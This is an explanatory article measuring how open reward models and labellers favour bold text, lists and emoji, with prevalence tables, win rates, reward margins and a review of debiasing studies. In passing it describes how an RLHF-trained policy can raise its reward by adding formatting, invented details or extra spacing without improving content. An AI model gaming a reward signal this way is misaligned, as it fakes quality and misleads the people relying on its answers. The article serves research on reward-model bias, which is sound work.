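# How strongly reward models favour lists, bold text and emoji, compared with how often preferred answers contain them

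## What does it mean for a reward model to rely on formatting?

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to output a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train chat models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model relies on formatting to the extent that the score changes when someone changes only how an answer looks, for example by turning advice into a bulleted list, putting a phrase in bold, or adding an emoji to the end of a paragraph.

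Relying on formatting in this sense is not necessarily a fault. Numbered steps help a reader who is assembling a bookshelf, so a reward model that predicts that reader's preference well should score them above a dense paragraph. To judge whether a reward model relies on formatting too much, a researcher has to compare its scores with something else, such as the labels it learned from or the choices people make between the same two versions.

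### From one prompt to a trained chat model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions, then collect preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

Suppose a user asks how to keep cut flowers fresh, and a chat model drafts two answers. One recommends trimming the stems and changing the water every day. The other recommends adding a spoonful of sugar but doesn't mention changing the water. A labeller marks the first as better. The labeller may be a paid annotator, a visitor to a public website or another language model. The prompt, the two answers and the mark make up one preference pair. The labeller usually gives no reason, so anyone who later studies the pair has to guess why that answer won.

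Developers gather thousands of such pairs, sometimes hundreds of thousands. They take a language model, often the same one that already answers questions, and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. They then train the model on the pairs to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones.

The finished reward model now stands in for the labeller. A second model, the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developers use the scores in one of several ways:

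- In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest reward.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the policy drifts far from its starting point.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on labelled pairs directly, without scores, though a reward model can supply the labels.

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert describes RLHF as largely about style, so it can readily affect formatting.

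*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy can usually change its format more easily than it can improve the quality of its content, which is why researchers study formatting in particular. A model with no knowledge of cut flowers can still put "trim the stems" in bold. If bold text raises the score, training may therefore add bold text without improving the advice.

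### How labels become scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes:

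P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the stem-trimming answer 2.0 and the sugar answer 1.0, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the stem-trimming answer is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

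Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad. For one pair it is:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the labeller chose the stem-trimming answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chose the sugar, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeller rejected, which is 0.27 if the labeller chose stem-trimming and 0.73 if the labeller chose the sugar. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change its scores.

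*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In a regression, a feature gains weight if it helps to predict the outcome, for whatever reason. Suppose preferred answers contain bold text more often than the rejected answers they are paired with, and nothing else in the answers accounts for the gap. A higher score for bold text then lowers the average loss, even if no labeller ever chose an answer for its bold text. Labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions and disagreement about values, and the loss function has no term that separates these influences from quality. Researchers have to test the trained model to find out how much weight it gives a format.

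### What the formats look like to a program

Chat models mostly write in Markdown, a notation that marks formatting with ordinary characters. A user's screen turns the double asterisks around a phrase into heavier type, while a reward model typically receives the asterisks themselves. Here is one short answer in plain prose and in the three formats:

```
PLAIN PROSE
Trim the stems, change the water daily and keep the vase out of the sun.

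BOLD TEXT
**Trim the stems**, change the water daily and keep the vase out of the sun.

LIST
- Trim the stems.
- Change the water daily.
- Keep the vase out of the sun.

EMOJI
Trim the stems, change the water daily and keep the vase out of the sun. 🌷
```

The bold version differs from the plain one by four asterisks, and the emoji version by one symbol and a space. The list version changes more, because it breaks one sentence into three, drops a comma and an "and", and adds line breaks. Comparing it with the plain version therefore tests a little more than the effect of bullets.

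Programs find these formats by searching for patterns of characters. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of votes on a French government website that compares chatbots, includes the patterns it used. The pattern for bold text is two asterisks, at least one character that is not an asterisk, then two more asterisks. The pattern for a list item is a hyphen, asterisk or plus sign followed by a space, or a number followed by a full stop and a space. A character counts as an emoji if it falls in the ranges that Unicode, the international standard for text characters, sets aside for emoji.

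Other researchers count formatting differently, so the same answer can produce different numbers. For the bold phrase "Trim the stems", Zilinskas and colleagues would count one bold passage. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts double asterisks, which gives two. When trying to remove the reliance on formatting, Zhang and colleagues count bold words, which gives three. For lists, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a yes-or-no flag. Its example of a list is a running sentence with the items numbered "1)", "2)" and "3)", which a search for numbers followed by full stops would miss.

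Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes use similar counts. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang count the headers, bold elements and lists in each answer, and measure its length, to estimate a chatbot's standing with style held constant. Arena, the organisation behind that leaderboard, later added an emoji count.

### Prevalence and the label preference rate

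Prevalence is the share of answers in a dataset that contain a given format. It is the easiest figure to compute, but on its own it doesn't show which answers labellers chose.

The label preference rate is the share of discordant pairs in which the labeller preferred the answer with the format. A pair is discordant when exactly one of its two answers contains the format. For bold text, the rate excludes pairs in which both answers use it or neither does, because the labeller had no choice between bold and plain text.

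An invented dataset of 1,000 preference pairs shows how far apart the two figures can lie.

| | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where only the preferred answer has the format | 32 | 150 |
| Pairs where only the rejected answer has it | 8 | 110 |
| Pairs where both have it | 10 | 250 |
| Pairs where neither has it | 950 | 490 |
| Prevalence among preferred answers | 4.2% | 40% |
| Prevalence among rejected answers | 1.8% | 36% |
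| Label preference rate | 80% | 58% |

Only 42 of the 1,000 preferred answers contain bold text. In the 40 discordant pairs, labellers preferred the answer with bold text 32 times, a label preference rate of 80%. Lists are roughly ten times as common among the preferred answers, but labellers favour them much less. So a reward model that nearly always scores bold text higher is consistent with a dataset in which only 4% of preferred answers contain it.

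Many published tables give only the prevalence of a format among preferred and rejected answers. That isn't enough to calculate the label preference rate, which also depends on how many pairs have the format in both answers. With 42 bold answers on the preferred side and 18 on the rejected side, the rate could range from 70%, if no pair had bold text in both answers, to 100%, if all 18 bold rejected answers were paired with bold preferred ones.

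Rates for rare formats are also noisy. A rate of 80% from 40 pairs has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The label preference rate also doesn't isolate the effect of formatting, because the two answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways. Zhang and colleagues illustrate lists with a request for five countries whose names start with S. The preferred answer is a numbered list with a friendly opening line. The rejected answer names five countries on a single line, two of which aren't in the preferred answer. The judge may have chosen the preferred answer for the list, the greeting, or neither. The same problem arises across a whole dataset if, for instance, stronger chat models use more bold text, because the label preference rate for bold then partly measures the strength of the models.

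### The format win rate and the reward margin

The other two quantities describe the reward model instead of the labels. Researchers measure both on minimal pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ only in whether the format is present. Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained a format and removed it. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to strengthen a feature, then rewrite the result to undo the change, and compared the two rewritten versions. They added the second rewrite because a language model tends to alter other things as it rewrites, and part of that error cancels when both versions have been rewritten.

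The format win rate is the share of minimal pairs in which the version with the format gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. At 50%, the format raises the score as often as it lowers it. If bold text raises the score in 120 of 200 pairs, leaves it unchanged in 20 and lowers it in 60, the format win rate is 65%. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a similar measure called skew, which counts only strict increases, so the same results give 60%.

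The reward margin is the score of the version with the format minus the score of the version without it. It measures the size of the change, which the win rate leaves out. Suppose bold text adds exactly 0.1 to the score of every answer. The format win rate is then 100%, but for a margin of 0.1 the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that labellers would choose the bold version only 52.5% of the time. If bold text added 3 points instead, the win rate would still be 100% and the predicted preference would be 95%. A format win rate therefore does not predict how often people prefer the format.

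Margins are hard to compare across reward models because different models use different scales. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured how reward models respond to gendered pronouns. One model's average score gap was 26.975 and another's was 0.002, which they attribute to the models' scales rather than to a difference in bias. They therefore compare models only by measures that depend on which version scored higher, as the format win rate does, and interpret margins only within a single model.

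Within one reward model, it helps to compare the margin for a formatting feature with the spread of scores among ordinary answers to the same prompt. A margin of 0.1 for bold text will seldom change which answer best-of-n sampling keeps if those scores typically differ by 5 points, but it often will if they differ by 0.2.

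## How often do preferred and rejected answers contain lists, bold text and emoji?

Emoji are rare in preference data, unlike lists. Bold text is rare in two large datasets used to train reward models, but common in newer collections of chatbot answers. Labellers choose the answer with lists or bold text more often than not, usually by a moderate margin. The emoji counts are too small to show a clear preference.

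### Prevalence in four datasets

Zhang and colleagues counted formats in four sets of preference pairs:

- RLHFlow-Preference merges many open datasets, some with labels from people and some with labels from language models. Developers have trained a series of open reward models on it.
- LMSYS-Arena holds votes by users of Chatbot Arena on pairs of answers from more than 70 models.
- AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 prompts. GPT-4 compares each model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 also wrote. Zhang and colleagues pooled the results for 258 models.
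- UltraFeedback contains answers that GPT-4 scored separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the higher average counts as preferred.

In the table below, each cell gives the percentage of preferred answers that contain the format, followed by the percentage of rejected answers.

| Dataset | Pairs | Labeller | Bold text | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
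| RLHFlow-Preference | 700,000 | Mixture | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| LMSYS-Arena | 49,865 | People | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
| AlpacaEval | 169,927 | GPT-4 | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | GPT-4 | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 |

Emoji appear in fewer than 2% of answers in every dataset. Bold text appears in anywhere from about 2% of preferred answers in RLHFlow-Preference to 43% in AlpacaEval, which is a benchmark rather than a training set. Lists appear in at least 15% of preferred answers in every dataset. So if a reward model strongly favours a format it has rarely seen, that format is much more likely to be bold text or emoji than lists. Lists are so common that Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of the pairs in a training set drawn from UltraFeedback when they deleted every pair containing bold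 text or a list.

The paper's text and table give different figures. The text reports bold text in fewer than 2% of answers and lists about 20 times as often. In the table, UltraFeedback has bold text in about 3% of answers and lists in about 31%, roughly eleven times as many.

Bold text appears in only 2.40% of the preferred answers in RLHFlow-Preference, but the dataset is so large that this amounts to 16,800 answers. Emoji appear in about 3,400 preferred answers. A reward model trained on the whole dataset therefore has many examples of both to learn from.

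Preferred answers are also longer in all four datasets. They average 192 words in LMSYS-Arena, against 160 for rejected answers, and 325 words in AlpacaEval, against 239. A longer answer has more room for a list or a bold phrase, so the difference in length may explain some of the difference in formatting.

### How often the answer with the format won

These shares only set limits on the label preference rate, because an unknown number of pairs have the format in both answers. For bold text, the lowest possible rate is 58% in RLHFlow-Preference, 63% in LMSYS-Arena, 72% in AlpacaEval and 55% in UltraFeedback. For lists, the lowest possible rate is between 55% and 58% in all four. Only emoji in RLHFlow-Preference are more common among rejected answers, and their rate can't be higher than 45%.

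The true rates could be well above these minimums. If lists appeared independently in the two answers of each LMSYS-Arena pair, about 12% of pairs would have lists in both answers, and the label preference rate for lists would be 58%. But a user who asks for ten gift ideas will probably get a list from both chatbots. If 25% of pairs had two lists, the same published shares would imply a rate of 67%.

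Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train several leading open reward models. They asked GPT-4o whether each answer was formatted as a list. When only one answer in a pair was, the labeller had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For comparison, the labeller chose an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time.

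Skywork pools several datasets, and not all of its labels come from people, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as human preferences. The 65.5% is best read as the preference in a reward model's training data, whether or not the labels came from people. If 500 of the pairs were discordant, the figure's margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

Whether lists are more common in preferred or rejected answers can also depend on the type of prompt. Zhang and colleagues counted discordant pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. Among its ordinary chat prompts, 3.69% of pairs had a list only in the preferred answer and 0.64% only in the rejected one, a label preference rate of 85%. Among its safety prompts, the figures were 3.68% and 8.36%, a rate of 31%. The rate is probably lower for safety prompts because the preferred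 answer to a dangerous request is often a short refusal, while the rejected answer sets out the steps. Each rate is based on few pairs, but together they show how an average over a whole dataset can hide opposite preferences.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides larger counts for three datasets with human votes. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to mark which answer in each pair used more of a given format, or to mark the format as irrelevant. They then compared those marks with the votes. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of 101 pairs by hand. Where both they and Gemini marked a difference in structured formatting, they agreed on which answer had more of it 89% of the time.

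Their measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of choices agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Chance agreement is fixed at 50% here, so a kappa of κ means that the more heavily formatted answer won in (κ + 1)/2 of the pairs that differed. The next table uses this conversion. Each cell gives the share of pairs that differed in the format, followed by the share of those pairs won by the answer with more of it.

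| | Chatbot Arena, mid-2024 | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italics | 60%, won 57% | 31%, won 77% | 2%, won 68% |
| Numbered lists | 48%, won 58% | 30%, won 70% | 16%, won 73% |
| Emoji | 2%, won 54% | 1%, won 55% | 1%, won 39% |

The Chatbot Arena column covers 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with votes from experts and non-experts. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial or value-laden topics, where chatbots evidently use little bold text.

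These win rates are similar to the label preference rate, but not identical. A pair counts as different here if one answer has two bold phrases and the other has ten, even though both contain bold text. The bold row also includes italics.

The emoji figures are all uncertain because they come from few pairs. Two per cent of 10,000 pairs is about 200, which gives a margin of error of around 7 percentage points, and PRISM has only about 80 relevant pairs. The votes are consistent with a mild liking for emoji, a mild dislike or no preference.

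### Human and GPT-4 labels

Zhang and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that GPT-4 typically favours formatting more strongly than people do. It hardly supports their other conclusion, that GPT-4 favours emoji while people don't.

GPT-4's choices favour bold text more than human votes do in one dataset, but less in another. Bold text is 2.5 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones in AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 labelled, compared with 1.7 times in the human votes of LMSYS-Arena. The ratio is only 1.2 in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness led GPT-4 to judge mainly on content. The ratio for lists is about 1.2 in all three datasets, which shows no sign of a difference between GPT-4 and people.

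The LMSYS-Arena figures cast doubt on the emoji claim. Emoji appear in 0.73% of the answers that people preferred and 0.62% of those they rejected, or about 364 answers against 309. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in thirty, so the votes slightly favour emoji. The gap is smaller in GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, where the shares are 1.08% and 1.00%.

Only AlpacaEval has clearly more emoji in the answers GPT-4 preferred than in those it rejected. Its 169,927 pairs reuse the same 805 reference answers, so an emoji in one reference answer can count up to 258 times. The pairs therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

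Comparing people and GPT-4 on the same pairs is fairer, because then the answers can't account for the difference. MultiPref allows this, since GPT-4 Turbo labelled every pair that the human annotators did. Findeis and colleagues report the results as a strength score, which is kappa multiplied by the share of pairs that differ in the format. For bold and italics, the score was 0.15 to 0.17 across four sets of human labels and 0.21 for GPT-4 Turbo. Since 31% of the pairs differed, people chose the answer with more bold or italics in roughly 74% to 77% of those pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in roughly 84%.

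The preference for structured formatting, which includes lists, followed the same pattern. Its strength was 0.22 to 0.26 for people, with experts at the lower end, and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues think GPT-4 Turbo may be following simpler rules of thumb than people, and that non-experts may be following simpler ones than experts. GPT-4 seems to favour formatting more than people do, but the gap is much smaller than AlpacaEval alone would suggest.

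### Bold text in newer data

Bold text has become far more common in Chatbot Arena. In the LMSYS-Arena data, the shares of preferred and rejected answers with bold text add up to 12.15%, so at most 12.15% of pairs had bold text in either answer. In the mid-2024 sample, one answer used more bold or italics than the other in 60% of pairs. Italics and the restriction to English may explain some of this roughly fivefold increase, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

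The preference for bold text may have weakened as more chatbots used it. The label preference rate in LMSYS-Arena was at least 63%, while in the later sample the answer with more bold or italics won 57% of the time. These measures differ, and a choice between some bold text and more of it is a weaker test than a choice between some and none. A real decline is still plausible, because bold text may once have helped voters pick out the stronger chatbots and would have stopped helping once most chatbots used it.

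The next large release, Arena Human Preference 140K, covers votes from April to July 2025. LMArena (2025), now called Arena, stored Markdown counts with every conversation but did not publish the share of answers with each format. It did estimate how strongly style predicted the votes, and found the estimates fairly stable over time.

In a blog post, Andy Liu (2026) used about 98,000 of these votes to predict the winner from eleven features of style alone. Given one winning and one losing case, the model ranked the winning case higher 65.6% of the time. Word count was the strongest predictor, followed by bold text. More bullet points slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning when the other features were held constant. This fits the suspicion that lists seem popular partly because the answers that contain them are longer, although Liu counted numbered lists separately.

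To reduce the influence of the chatbots' strength, Liu also looked at contests between chatbots whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. Style predicted the winner in 58.5% of these contests, down from 65.6% without this restriction, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Voters in the 2025 data also sometimes rejected the more formatted answer. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,000 pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and the rejected one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. All the pairs came from single-turn English conversations without code.

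## How do open reward models score the same answer with and without the formatting?

Most of the open reward models tested score an answer higher when it contains bold text. Lists raise the score in some models and make no consistent difference in others, while emoji raise it in some and lower it in others. These results mostly show how often a format raises the score. The clearest figures on the size of the effect come from a single reward model, in which bold text adds a little, emoji subtract a lot, and lists matter mainly in how-to guides.

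### The minimal-pair test

Zhang and colleagues compared seven judges on the same minimal pairs, which they built as follows:

1. They took prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena.
2. They generated answers with seven small open chat models: two versions each of Llama and Qwen, and one each of Mistral, Gemma and ChatGLM.
3. They selected answers that contained a given format and removed it, which left two versions of each answer.
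4. They collected 200 such pairs for each format and had every judge evaluate both versions.

They then calculated the format win rate and took a rate near 50% as the sign of an unbiased judge.

With only 200 pairs, chance affects each rate. The standard error of a share p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 50% that gives:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points and the margin of error is about 7, so a win rate of 55% is not clearly different from 50%. Near 95%, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. These figures account only for random variation in which answers were sampled. Removing the formatting in a different way could also change the results.

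Lists are harder to remove cleanly than bold text or emoji. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user wants tips for a surprise birthday party. The Markdown answer has a heading and three bullet points. The plain version keeps the heading's words, "Planning Tips", and puts each tip on its own line without a bullet. Few people writing plain prose would lay it out like that, so a reward model might score it lower because it looks unfinished. A high win rate for lists could therefore partly reflect the plain version's awkward layout.

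### Win rates for seven judges

FsfairX, OffsetBias-RM and ArmoRM all score each answer separately. The first two are standard Bradley–Terry reward models, while ArmoRM rates several qualities and combines the ratings. Zephyr is a chat model trained with DPO and has no scoring layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored each answer by dividing the probability Zephyr assigns to it by the probability Zephyr's base model assigns to it, then taking the logarithm.

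The other three judges compare two answers instead of scoring each one. The pairwise model estimates which of the two a labeller would prefer. Skywork-Critic and GPT-4 Turbo each write out a verdict. GPT-4 Turbo is the only closed model in the test.

| Judge | Type | Bold text | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | Generative critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model with several ratings | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
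| Pairwise model | Pairwise preference model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed language model as judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Bradley–Terry reward model | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr | DPO model | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% |

Bold text has the most consistent results. The bold version's win rate is between 95.5% and 99.25% in four of the six open models and 77.5% in OffsetBias-RM. Only Zephyr usually gives it a lower score.

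Lists have a clear advantage in four of the open models, but not in ArmoRM. For Zephyr, Zhang and colleagues published incompatible results, with a win rate of 50% in their main table but 82% wins and no ties in a more detailed appendix table. The 82% may be a copying error, because Skywork-Critic, one row above, has the same figure, and the appendix table repeats Skywork-Critic's results under the wrong headings elsewhere. The paper's text also fits the 50% figure better, since it describes Zephyr as favouring only exclamation marks and links.

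Two smaller mismatches don't change the overall pattern. The detailed results imply 71% instead of 75.75% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists, and 98.75% instead of 99.25% for Skywork-Critic on bold text.

The models differ most on emoji. Skywork-Critic almost always picks the version with the emoji added back, but FsfairX scores that version lower in 85% of pairs. ArmoRM's 55% is within the margin of error of 50%, which would mean no preference.

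The three judges that compare answers favour lists, bold text and emoji, whereas none of the four that score answers separately clearly favours emoji. Seven judges are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be plausible, because a judge comparing two otherwise identical answers can base its choice only on the formatting.

Further training can shift these preferences. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to reduce several biases, but not those for formatting. After this training, the win rate for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84% and the rate for emoji from 15% to 28%. All three changes are larger than sampling error would explain.

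### What a win rate leaves out

The four models that score answers separately produced no ties on bold text, lists or emoji. Their scores are decimal numbers, and almost any change to the text shifts them slightly. The test counts even the smallest increase as a full win.

In an example from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, FsfairX preferred one answer to another by only about 0.016, scoring them −3.0312 and −3.0468. For that gap, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 50.4% chance that a labeller would choose the higher-scoring answer. The gap also seems to be the smallest that the model could produce between scores of that size. Both scores are multiples of 1/64, up to rounding, and 1/64 is the distance between neighbouring values in that range in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning.

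GPT-4 Turbo judged 53% of the list pairs to be ties, chose the list in 44.5%, and chose the plain version in 2.5%. Counting each tie as half a win, the list's win rate is 71%, close to the 68.5% under FsfairX. But FsfairX had no ties and scored the plain version higher in 31.5% of pairs. The pairwise model's 70.5% win rate for emoji also includes many ties. It chose the emoji in 48.5% of pairs, the plain version in 7.5%, and neither in 44%.

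A win rate near 50% doesn't show that a model ignores a format. ArmoRM's score changed in all 200 list pairs, rising in about half and falling in the rest. The changes may have been negligible, or lists may have helped some answers a lot and harmed others just as much. Telling these apart requires the reward margins.

### Rewriting an answer twice

In a large set of answers, those with the format usually differ from those without it in other ways too, as do the two answers in an ordinary preference pair. If the average margin is estimated as the difference between the two groups' average scores, it can therefore include the effects of those other differences.

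Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, address this problem with double rewriting, the approach that Bharadwaj and colleagues also took. GPT-4o changes one attribute of an answer and then changes it back. The researchers compare the two rewritten versions, so that GPT-4o's unintended edits cancel out:

- If the original has the attribute, the margin is the score of the second rewrite, which restores it, minus the score of the first, which removed it.
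- If the original lacks the attribute, the margin is the score of the first rewrite, which added it, minus the score of the second, which took it out again.

The researchers tested double rewriting on an attribute that a reward model should ignore, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The reward model FsfairX gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across the experiment, the estimates from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while those from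 single rewriting moved further from zero as typos increased.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must be the same, on average, whether the attribute is added or removed, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute. Lists could violate the first assumption, because a language model may shorten sentences when it turns prose into bullets and add linking words when it turns bullets into prose. Deleting bold markers and emoji leaves the rest of the answer intact, so the second rewrite has little to correct.

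Reber and colleagues tested three of the same models as Zhang and colleagues (FsfairX, OffsetBias-RM and ArmoRM), but measured the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment, not bold text, lists or emoji. They report the effects as Cohen's d, which divides the average change in score by the spread of scores so that models with different scales can be compared.

Simple comparisons of averages gave much larger effects than double rewriting did for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller effects for sentiment. Much of the apparent preference for long answers came from other differences between long and short answers. OffsetBias-RM's improvement over FsfairX on length was smaller than it appeared in the simple comparison.

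Reber and colleagues also found that an attribute's effect on answers that already have it can differ substantially from its effect on answers that don't. Zhang and colleagues measured only the first effect, because they started from answers in which a chat model had already used the format. Adding bold text to an answer that a chat model wrote without it could produce a different win rate.

### How many points each format adds

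Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured the margins for bold text, lists and emoji. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model that then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Language models rewrote each answer into one version with the format and one without it. Comparing two rewrites has the same advantage as in RATE. The researchers used three rewriting models from different companies so that one model's habits would be less likely to explain the results.

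The test used 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets and 64 artificial prompts asking for how-to guides to everyday tasks. The table shows the average margin with its 95% confidence interval. The percentages are the predicted chance that a labeller would choose the version with the format, calculated by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the average margin.

| Format | Margin, broad prompts | Predicted preference | Margin, how-to prompts | Predicted preference |
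|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 ± 0.09 | 60% | +1.04 ± 0.17 | 74% |
| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | 50% | +2.30 ± 0.28 | 91% |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | 10% | −1.48 ± 0.20 | 19% |

On broad prompts, bold text has a reliable but modest effect on this model's scores. Zhang and colleagues did not test this model, and the effect could be larger in the models they did test. The modest effect is consistent with *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which reports that the same model chose the correct answer in 86.5% of RM-Bench's hard cases, where the wrong answer has the richer formatting.

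The preference for bold text doesn't extend to italics, which lowered the average score by 0.60 on broad prompts and 0.74 on how-to prompts.

Across broad prompts, lists make no measurable difference to the average score, but in how-to guides they raise scores more than any other format tested. Readers following instructions probably do want numbered steps, so much of this preference may be justified. The near-zero average could mean that lists hardly affect scores for most prompts, or that they raise scores for some and lower them for others.

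Skywork-V2-8B scores answers lower with emoji in both sets. FsfairX and OffsetBias-RM usually do too, so all three Bradley–Terry models in these tests tend to favour bold text and penalise emoji. OffsetBias-RM is a further-trained FsfairX, however, so these are not three independent cases. Skywork-Critic comes from the same developer as Skywork-V2-8B, but it chose the version with emoji in 95.5% of pairs.

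### An automated search for other preferences

Wang and colleagues ran the formatting test mainly to check their method, which is meant to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for. A language model reads answers with their scores and suggests features that might be raising the scores. The researchers measure the margin for each feature and have a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between the versions with and without it. They keep the features that the reward model scores highly and Claude rejects, have a language model propose variations on them, and repeat.

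On prompts about political opinions, the search began with typos because one of the sampled answers contained one. Typos lowered Skywork-V2-8B's score by 0.40, and doubled words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra space between words, raised it by 0.91. Putting three spaces between words raised it by 0.41, although Claude chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The preference for extra spacing held up on new prompts and appeared for most conversational topics.

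Triple spacing adds about as many points as bold text does on broad prompts. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but both margins come from the same reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. The model can evidently add 0.4 points for a change that makes an answer harder to read. Invented details gained far more, with answers that included them scoring an average of 2.52 points higher when users asked about events that never happened.

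The search produced 17 candidate biases for the final test, and 10 passed. None concerned bold text or emoji, but this is only weak evidence that reward models don't favour them. The search counts a preference as a bias only if Claude disagrees with it, so it would discard a preference for bold text if Claude shared it.

### Other recent tests

Several newer studies examine reward models without separating lists, bold text and emoji. Sun and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of answers, each with the same words in Markdown and in plain text. The difference between the two scores is a reward margin, but the pairs mix headings, lists, bold text and code blocks, and the main results report accuracy on RM-Bench rather than the margin.

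The researchers used the pairs to examine the internal state of reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that state into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of input. One feature in an early layer responded to the markers for bold text, and another responded to double asterisks wherever they appeared. Most of the features related to Markdown were in layers 1 to 3 of 32, so the models detect the characters almost immediately. This alone doesn't show whether a particular marker raises or lowers the score.

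*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: Skywork-V2-8B, two smaller or differently built models from the same series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. It measured how the models respond to length, expressions of uncertainty, the position of an answer among several options, agreement with the user, and the writing styles of particular chat models. It did not test bold text, lists or emoji separately.

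In the length tests, the reward models scored a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct one, which was either concise, at about 171 words, or padded to about 477. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored the wrong answer above it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Win rates for formatting from 2024 models may likewise not apply to models whose developers have since tried to correct a preference for formatting.

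Other preferences persisted in the newer models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model scored that answer above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time.

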